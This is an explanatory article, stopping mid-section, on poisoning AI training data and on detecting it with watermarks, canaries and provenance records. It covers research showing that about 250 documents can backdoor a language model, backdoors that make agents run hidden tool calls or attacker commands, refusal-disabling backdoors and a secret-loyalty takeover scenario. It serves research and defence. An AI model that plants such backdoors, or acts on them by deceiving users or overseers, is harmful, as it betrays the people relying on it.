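# Detecting manipulated training data: poisoning, dataset watermarks and provenance records, and what targeted attacks get past them

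## What do poisoning, watermarking and provenance mean for a training set?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples a model learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its survey of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. As defences, dataset owners watermark their data, changing it slightly so that they can recognise it later, and some keep provenance records of where it came from. Watermarking and poisoning often use the same techniques, which is one reason people mix up what a given test can show.

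### How a model learns from examples

A developer building a classifier to read road signs for a car's camera might collect 100,000 photographs and have people give each one a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns each photograph into an internal list of numbers, called a representation, and uses that list to compute a probability for every label. The training program measures how far those probabilities are from the label supplied with the photograph, a distance called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with the next photographs, many thousands of times.

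Nothing in that loop checks whether a label is true. If most photographs with a certain scratch in the corner carry the label "speed limit 50", training adjusts the parameters to treat the scratch as evidence for that label. The developer then measures accuracy on photographs kept out of training, and the accuracy looks fine if none of them has the scratch.

Developers of large models train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge, loosely checked collection of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly from web pages. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set chosen for a particular job. The road-sign developer might well download someone else's pretrained image model and fine-tune it on the 100,000 signs. After pretraining, a chatbot's developer fine-tunes the model on good answers and uses reinforcement learning,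 in which scores for the model's own answers replace labels. Together, these steps are usually called post-training.

An attacker can target any of these stages. Pretraining data are the easiest to reach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that they include personal websites and blog posts, which anyone can publish. Fine-tuning sets are smaller and usually harder for an outsider to tamper with.

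Many chatbots also search the web while they compose an answer. The text they find is added to the prompt and doesn't change the model's parameters, but the press often calls manipulating it poisoning too. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study in which about 13 words of planted text in a search result got a fictional product into 38 to 51 percent of the answers that drew on it. Inspecting training data would not detect this attack, because the planted text was never in the training set. Removing the text from what the system retrieves ends its effect, whereas the effect of poisoned training data stays in the parameters even after the original web page is gone.

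### Kinds of poison

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls an availability attack. In one early case, a filter trained on spam emails stuffed with words from legitimate mail began to block genuine messages. On the road-sign data, an attacker could swap labels at random. This may require poisoning a large share of the data, and the damage shows up in the developer's ordinary accuracy figures.

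A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one chosen input, or a small set of inputs, and leaves its other answers unchanged. For example, an attacker might want a classifier to read the stop sign at one particular junction as "speed limit 50" in a car's camera images. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign, and the classifier would still label ten thousand test photographs of other signs correctly.

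A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, pattern or feature chosen by the attacker. In the earliest example that NIST lists, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards it assigned the class to any image with the patch. To attack a classifier that reads road signs, someone could poison the training set and later put a sticker on a sign as the trigger. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data.

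Sources use these terms differently. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks*, for instance, counts the backdoor as the most common kind of targeted attack. The two are worth separating because a backdoor has a trigger that a defender can search for, while a targeted attack on one photograph has none. Both differ from evasion, which fools a classifier trained on clean data, for example by putting tape on a real sign.

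Attacks also differ in whether they use wrong labels. A dirty-label attack does, for example by labeling a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit 50". A person looking through the pictures could catch that. In a clean-label attack, every altered example has the label a careful human would give it, so the same person would find no labels to correct. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic in many settings. People who write malware, for example, can submit files to a platform that collects samples, but antivirus software labels them. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

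The amount of poisoned data can be given as a number of examples or as a share of the dataset, called the poison rate. If 100 of the 100,000 photographs are poisoned, the poison rate is 0.1 percent. The difference matters because the number of poisoned examples can stay small while the dataset grows, as in the experiments where Anthropic and two British institutes planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the behaviour the attacker intended appears. If the sticker makes the model classify 95 of 100 stop signs as speed limits, the attack success rate is 95 percent.

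### Marks and records

A dataset watermark is a deliberate change to a dataset that its owner can later detect, either in the data or in a model trained on them. Suppose a company publishes the road-sign photographs and adds a very faint pattern to a tenth of them, computed from a secret number called the key. The pictures look ordinary to anyone without the key, which the company can use to test for the pattern. A canary is a unique, randomly chosen item that the owner places in the dataset, such as a picture of an invented sign. If a model is later found to have learned this item, that is evidence that it was trained on the dataset.

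A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain can put a new picture at an old address. A hash published with the list would expose the swap. A provenance record is broader and includes who took the photographs, who labelled them and what anyone did to them afterwards. Its keeper often adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret can produce but anyone can check.

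Neither the hash nor the signature shows whether the photographs were trustworthy to begin with. If the file was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, the poisoned file will always match it. This is presumably why NIST puts cleaning the dataset before protecting it with records and integrity checks.

### What a positive test is worth

Most of the methods in this field end in a statistical test, and these tests are easy to misread. Suppose the publisher of the road-sign data invents 100 signs, picks one at random, and puts only that one, the canary, in the dataset. Later the publisher gets a suspect classifier, measures its loss on all 100 signs against the same label, and finds that the canary has the lowest loss.

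If the classifier had never trained on the dataset, the canary would have a 1 in 100 chance of coming first, because only a random draw distinguished it from the other 99. The p-value is therefore 0.01. This is the probability of a result at least this strong if the developer had not used the data. It is not the probability that the developer didn't use it.

To see the difference, suppose the publisher runs the test on 1,000 classifiers from a model-sharing site, 10 of which trained on the dataset, and accuses the developer whenever the canary comes first. If the test catches 9 of the 10, its true positive rate, the share of real cases it finds, is 90 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of clean items it wrongly flags, is 1 percent. Since 990 of the classifiers are clean, the test wrongly flags about 10 of them, so roughly half of the 19 or so accusations are false.

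The publisher can reduce false accusations by drawing the canary from 10,000 invented signs. Chance would then produce a false accusation in about one in ten such surveys, but the test may miss more real cases because the canary has to rank above the 9,999 other signs. The same arithmetic applies to filters that look for poisoned examples. If a filter flags 1% of clean photographs and catches 90% of poisoned ones, running it over 100,000 photographs, 100 of them poisoned, would remove 999 clean pictures and leave 10 poisoned ones in.

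### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To check whether training data were altered, a defender can compare a file's hash with that of a trusted copy. This shows whether the file has changed since the hash was computed, but not whether the change was an attack or a harmless conversion to another image format. Provenance records show who had the chance to alter the file. Without a trusted copy, the defender has to examine the examples themselves for wrong labels or for images whose representations are unusual compared with their neighbours.

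Testing whether a dataset was used to train a model requires access to the model, or at least to its answers. The owner can test for a watermark or a canary. If the data contain neither, the owner can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training set. In one of the simplest versions NIST describes, the tester takes the average loss on training examples as a threshold and counts any example below it as a member. But a sharp, well-lit photograph of a stop sign will have a low loss in any competent classifier, whether or not it was in the training set. Picking a canary at random from a set of candidate signs avoids this problem, because the unused signs show what the loss would have been without training.

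A defender can check whether a model is compromised by examining its behaviour and internals. They can try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably flips the model's answers, or train a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. According to NIST, the second approach requires training thousands of models as examples for the classifier, and most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

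Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. Someone may corrupt a copy of the road-sign data that nobody trains on. A developer may use a watermarked dataset without permission and still end up with a sound classifier. Poisoned photographs may go into training and have no effect, because there were too few of them or because later training removed it. A model can also be compromised even if every photograph was clean. NIST describes model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly, and attacks through the training code, including one that only manipulates the random numbers used during training. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal these attacks. It is easier to reason from the model back to the data. Once a defender has caught a model misbehaving, poison forensics can trace the behaviour to the training examples responsible.

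### Who alters training data, and what is on record

The best-documented poisoning cases are fairly old, and the motive in most of them was ordinary crime. NIST's list of real poisoning attacks, which runs to March 2025, has three main entries. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's filter had learned, so that later malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, somebody submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware until the system misclassified that family. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave, and Microsoft withdrew it less than a day after its release. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. NIST does not describe any of these attacks as a backdoor.

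States have other reasons to poison training data. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda had been influencing popular chatbots. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication for US government contractors, adds that researchers at the Atlantic Council later found chatbots citing the network's pages. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching, so this is weak evidence that Pravda's articles changed any model's parameters, though they may have. ExecutiveGov also reports a military concern that an enemy could tamper with the pictures of vehicles used to train a targeting system.

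An insider already has access to the data, and ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warns businesses that the consequences can grow quickly when the attacker is an insider. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes research to prevent the most extreme scenario, in which an attacker plants a secret loyalty in an advanced AI system and the system then helps the attacker seize power. Nobody has reported a case of this happening.

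Some people poison data openly. In 2023 researchers at the University of Chicago announced Nightshade, a program that artists run over their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for a person to see, but they are meant to corrupt image generators whose developers take the pictures without asking. Another project, Poison Fountain, started in January 2026. According to Futurism, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. The project's stated aim is to damage machine intelligence, which its members regard as a threat to humanity. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for large US AI companies. A Reddit group for poisoning AI data, also started in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

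Opinion on the movement is split. The technology magazine Stuff (2026) published an argument that data poisoning is a modern form of civil disobedience, like the sabotage workers once used against employers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that the damage would spread beyond the companies the activists dislike. It argues that large developers filter their data heavily, while hospitals' and banks' models are more at risk because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. This seems right, but it applies best to bulk corruption like Poison Fountain's, because filters that remove large amounts of faulty code may not catch a few hundred carefully made documents.

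The movement's best-known success probably relied on live search rather than training. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search feature reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, a false story that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) links to the Reddit group. The answer cited a false news article, which suggests that the feature found the story through live search. Live search probably also explains a case described in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). A BBC journalist published a page about winning an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours, far less time than it takes to pretrain a model.

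The public record includes real attempts at data poisoning and, with the spam filter, the malware service and Tay, real damage. None of these sources documents a confirmed case in which someone planted a backdoor through training data and it harmed users of a deployed model. The closest is a claim by Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, that in January 2025 researchers documented how hidden prompts in code on GitHub had poisoned a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. Lakera's account is second-hand, and confirming it would require the original research. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor shows no signs until someone uses the trigger.

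## How few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor?

About 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and that number barely rises as the amount of clean data grows. More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned documents, but nobody has measured precisely how many more.

The first backdoors, including the one Gu and colleagues planted with patched images, were in image classifiers. Xinyun Chen and colleagues published another attack the same year, 2017, and papers on language models still cite their paper for the definition of a backdoor. Later researchers often reported the poison rate without showing whether the rate or the number of poisoned examples had determined the result. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

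### Why a trigger is cheap to learn

Suppose an attacker relabels 100 stop signs in the road-sign data as "speed limit 50" without altering the photographs. If the dataset also has 5,000 correctly labelled stop signs, there are 50 right labels for every wrong one, and the classifier will probably still recognise stop signs. Doubling the number of correctly labelled stop signs halves the influence of the wrong labels, so the share of poisoned examples matters in an attack like this.

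Now suppose the 100 relabelled signs also have a sticker on them. The clean photographs contain no stickers, so every stickered sign in the training data is labelled "speed limit 50". Doubling the number of clean photographs doesn't change that, because none of the new ones shows a stickered sign labelled "stop".

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a very simple classifier, which gives each feature of a photograph a weight and adds the weights up into a score for "speed limit 50". Let *t* be 1 if the photograph has a sticker and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the sticker's weight. After each photograph, training adjusts the weight:

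change in *w* = step size × error × *t*

The error is the gap between the label and the probability the classifier gave. On a clean photograph *t* is 0, so *w* doesn't change, however large the error. Each of the 100 poisoned photographs increases *w*, so *w* increases 100 times whether the rest of the dataset has ten thousand photographs or ten million.

The argument simplifies real networks, where the same parameters do several jobs and clean training can disturb what the network has learned about the sticker. It also fails if the trigger is common in clean data, which would then supply counterexamples, so an attacker would choose a rare trigger.

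Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that failed to produce a backdoor. When they mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones that used the same task and format, they got a reliable backdoor. This happened in both language models and an image classifier. They explain that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. A classifier that sees only stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit 50" might learn to apply that label to all stop signs, or to every image. Adding ordinary stop signs with correct labels rules out both possibilities and leaves the sticker as the feature that explains the different labels. So developers can't rely on diluting suspect data with clean data of the same kind to prevent a backdoor.

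### The same 250 documents at every size

Before 2025, the usual assumption was that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, mostly used 0.1 percent. Developers generally train larger models on more text, so under this assumption larger models are harder to attack. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To control 0.1 percent of it, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in their experiments.

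They trained 72 models from scratch to test the assumption. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

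The researchers used a crude backdoor from Zhang and colleagues, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test whether it worked, they let each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. It is low for fluent text and very high for gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

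The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the rise in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007 percent of the 6-billion-token corpus, 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The backdoor worked just as well even though the share fell by a factor of about 43. Such a small share also leaves very little for anyone searching the corpus to find.

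The timing of the backdoor during training supports the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues found that it appeared at a similar stage in models of all sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. These documents were scattered at random, so a model halfway through its corpus had seen about half of them, whatever the size of the corpus. A larger model had read far more clean text by then, which might have diluted the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects may partly cancel.

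The threshold for this attack is therefore between 100 and 250 documents. This range applies to one behaviour and one training method, and other experiments found different thresholds.

### What else changes the number

Souly and colleagues next tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, a less destructive change than collapsing into gibberish because the model must still write sensibly. To save compute, they started from a checkpoint about halfway through the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training with poisoned data mixed in. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Runs with very different poison rates had about the same attack success rate after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

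The arrangement of the examples mattered somewhat. During training, a model adjusts its parameters once per batch of examples. When poisoned examples made up half of a batch, the attack needed more of them in total than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so crowding the poison into a few batches wastes some of it. In another test, with batches made up entirely of poison, planting the backdoor took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,000 examples. An outsider who posts documents on the web can't control which batches they end up in, but random scattering helps the attack.

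The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

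They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each added poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves the success rate towards 1. Dataset size has only a weak effect. Making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 percent success rate by about a sixth. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not depend on dataset size at all. The researchers say that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, so the exact form is tentative.

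Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to a sixteenth. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed mostly undid their effect.

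Planting a harder behaviour took more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, issue a hidden tool call. The experiment covered 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome, but the threshold was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 percent attack success rate, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the backdoor took hold, and the training loss did not show whether it had.

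The effect of clean examples in *SilentCall* fits the account by Clarke and colleagues. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models made the hidden call on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. With fewer clean examples, the models tended to make the call during ordinary use too, where someone might notice it. An attacker who fine-tunes an agent this way therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but no more than the number of clean examples if it is to stay hidden.

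### What later training removes

Most developers keep training a model after it has seen the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models in which the German backdoor worked almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate declined slowly. In one case it fell roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. The rate of decline also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no rule from this.

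Immediately after poisoning, some models also switched to German when given a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked, which makes a tester less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

Examples that contradict the behaviour remove it much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 on 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent. Similar training brought it to nearly zero in Pythia. These tests favoured the defender, though, because the examples targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

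Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and don't know whether complex ones need more data. They also acknowledge that they didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, while commercial developers train on trillions. It would be surprising if the pattern stopped just above that size, but nobody has published a test at the scale of leading commercial models.

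### Backdoors that survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues had tested a year earlier whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first fine-tuning them on good answers and then training them on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

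Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each on separate models, and three left a measurable effect in the finished chatbots. The first was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and it worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. It still survived when they lowered the share of poisoned training data to 0.001 percent. A second backdoor made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose private instructions. The third attack had no trigger and made models favour one product over another or repeat a false fact for any user who asked. The fourth was a backdoor meant to switch off the chatbot's refusals, but safety training overwrote it.

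An attacker could plausibly poison 0.1 percent of a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia at the moments it is copied for public download. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of a typical open training corpus, so an attacker could poison about 0.27 percent of the corpus through Wikipedia alone.

All of these attacks targeted what a chatbot writes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent act. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by writing commands for the computer to run. This post-training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning, preference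 training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent wrote the attacker's command.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary-looking text that occurs naturally in the intended victims' requests, so the attacker has nothing to do after the poisoning. They let the agent try each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives averages over three runs for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document they tried.

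| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: successes per try | Rare trigger: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Rare trigger: successes per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same corpus, so the difference comes from the model alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They may well be right, but they are extrapolating from three fairly small models, and results varied a lot between runs. With the ordinary trigger, success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24 to 84 percent depending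 on the seed.

Post-training made the backdoor more effective. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary trigger worked on 30 percent of prompts after pretraining and on 92 percent after fine-tuning. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it went from 3 to 56 percent. According to Hu and colleagues, a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, and clean fine-tuning teaches it that format, which allows the backdoor to take effect. A developer who tested the pretrained model would have seen much less of the problem, even if they knew the trigger.

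These results don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent, because the lowest poison rate Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents. By the same ratio, the 0.1 percent rate used for the table is about 500,000 documents. They ran each lower rate only once, on the 4-billion model with the rare trigger. With 2,500 documents, the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent for the same seed at the full rate. At 0.01 percent, with twenty times as many documents, it did so on only 0.8 percent, which the researchers attribute to noise. Still, the agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The ordinary trigger was almost nine times as successful as the rare one at the full rate and might have done better at the lower rates too, but they didn't test it there.

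It isn't obvious why some backdoors survive post-training and others don't, but most of these cases fit a pattern in which a backdoor disappears when later training covers the same behaviour. Safety training is full of harmful requests followed by refusals, and it overwrote the backdoor that was meant to switch refusals off. The German questions with English answers worked in the same way. The agents' clean training included nothing related to the attacker's command, which would explain why that backdoor survived. Zhang and colleagues point to a 2024 result that fits less well. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models with a lot of poisoned data, and safety training didn't remove them.

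### False medical claims

An attacker may also want a model to give everyone wrong answers about a subject, with no trigger needed. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical language models, they replaced or added text so that medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of a training corpus, and harmful answers to probing prompts rose by 4.8 percent. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

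The argument about stickers doesn't carry over directly, because a web corpus contains plenty of correct medical text that contradicts the false claims. For this kind of poisoning, the share of poisoned text still matters, but as a share of the text on the topic rather than of the whole corpus. Such a small amount of poison probably had an effect because 0.001 percent of a corpus can be a large part of its text on one narrow topic. If a corpus has 2,000 documents about a particular drug, adding 500 false ones makes them a fifth of all the documents on it, however many billions of words the corpus has on other subjects.

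Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares the medical statements in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. It caught about 92 percent of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. The screen helps patients, but it doesn't identify the training documents that caused the harmful answers, and it relies on a body of agreed facts that most subjects lack.

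### Why ordinary tests miss the poison

Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents were about as capable as clean ones. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they got the first word of a command right 67.2 percent of the time, against 64.6 percent for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5 percent of the time, against 11.9 percent. On ordinary command-line prompts, the poisoned models wrote the attacker's command in 0.0 percent of samples.

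One reason is that benchmarks don't contain the trigger. But poison also takes up some of the training and pulls the parameters away from where clean data would have put them, so one might expect a little general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates how large that damage should be.

Imagine a model with a single parameter θ. Its loss on clean data is θ², which is smallest at θ = 0, and its loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 1. If the poison rate is ε, training minimises the mixture

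(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The poison has moved the parameter by ε, and the loss on clean data has gone from 0 to ε². With 1 percent poison the clean loss is 0.0001, and with 0.1 percent it is 0.000001. A tenth of the poison costs a hundredth of the loss. This happens because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away from it costs almost nothing.

Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. The parameters move by about −εH⁻¹g, where g is the slope of the poison's loss at the clean optimum and H describes how steeply the clean training loss curves there. The loss on clean test data then rises by about

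(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

where G is the curvature of the test loss.

The condition about curvature also shows how a backdoor can be strong while the damage is tiny. The imaginary model could have a second parameter *w* that matters only when the trigger is present. The clean loss doesn't depend on *w*, so only the poison's loss term involves it. If that term is ε(*w* − 1)², its minimum is at *w* = 1 for any ε above zero. Given enough training, the model therefore learns the backdoor completely at any nonzero poison rate. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the number of poisoned examples still matters.

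Measurements don't follow the square law exactly. Halder and colleagues trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on text poisoned with gibberish or with switches into French, and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to ε*ᵃ*, but the exponent *a* wasn't 2 or any other whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. Their proof allows only whole-number exponents for a smooth model at its optimum, so they looked for an assumption that fails.

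Their answer has to do with rare examples and unfinished training. Much of what a model can learn from text is in rare examples, and they argue that this leaves many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Training makes slow progress along these. The longer it runs, the more of the clean signal it picks up there, but the further the poison can push the parameters too. Suppose that after training for a time *T* the remaining clean error has shrunk in proportion to *T*^(−β), while the poison's effect has grown as ε*T*^γ. The two are equal when *T* = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that point both are of size ε^(β/(β+γ)). Loss goes with the square of the error, so

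*a* = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, if β is 3 and γ is 1, *a* is 1.5, and a tenth of the poison does about a thirtieth of the damage. Early in training the exponent is closer to 1, because the model hasn't reached the flat bottom of the clean loss and a small push does proportional damage.

The exponent can be lower still. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solve exactly, some directions have only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned example can outweigh them. The poison rate then determines how many directions are affected, not how strongly each one is affected. Under one assumption about how common extreme examples are, the exponent is 0.5, so a tenth of the poison still does about a third of the damage. They acknowledge that connecting this model to real language models requires assumptions they haven't proved. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do,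 and they warn that the law they observed may not extend to very small rates.

For the smallest attacks, the choice of exponent probably matters little. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the 250 poisoned documents correspond to an ε of 1.6 in a million, and the square root of that is still only about 1 in 800. An effect of that size would be hard to see in their benchmark results. They tested a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and the largest change from the clean model was one percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning. Their score for the clean model on that test differed from the published score by one and a half points.

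## How can correctly labelled examples make a model fail on a chosen input?

An attacker can make a classifier misclassify one chosen photograph, the target, by adding correctly labelled photographs of something else to the training set. The added photographs look ordinary to a person, but the attacker has changed their pixels slightly so that training on them changes how the model classifies the target. The attacker doesn't alter the target or put it in the training set.

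### How a few points move a boundary

Suppose a network represents each road sign by two numbers, *x* and *y*, and its last layer separates stop signs from speed-limit signs with a straight line. The training set has stop signs at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and speed-limit signs at (4, 0) and (4, 2). One standard training method picks the line that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which here is the vertical line *x* = 2. The target is a stop sign at (1, 4.5). Its *x* is below 2, so the network classifies it correctly.

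The attacker now adds two photographs of speed-limit signs, labelled as speed-limit signs, whose representations are (1, 4) and (1, 5). The old line would get both of them wrong. After retraining, the line with the widest gap is

4*x* + 3*y* = 11

The left-hand side equals 0 and 6 for the stop signs, 16 and 22 for the original speed-limit signs, and 16 and 19 for the poisoned ones. All six are on the correct side of 11. The target is a stop sign, but its value is 17.5, so the classifier now labels it a speed-limit sign. The line has turned by about 37 degrees, even though every training example is correctly labelled.

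Small, coordinated changes to a photograph of a speed-limit sign can move its representation far from those of other speed-limit signs, because their effects add up across many numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If *x* were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each number by 8 in a random direction would typically move *x* by about 4, because most of the changes would cancel out. Raising the numbers with positive weights by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 would move *x* by about 246. Real networks are more complicated, but over short distances they behave enough like a weighted sum for small, coordinated changes to have large effects.

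### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this idea into an attack called feature collision. The attacker takes an ordinary picture *b* from the class they want the model to answer with, and looks for the picture *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *t* is the target and *f* gives the network's representation of a picture, taken just before the last layer. The first term is the squared distance to the target in representation space. The second is the squared distance to *b* in pixels, which keeps the poisoned picture looking like *b*. β sets the balance between them. If it is too low, a person may notice the changes, and if it is too high, the representation stays too far from the target.

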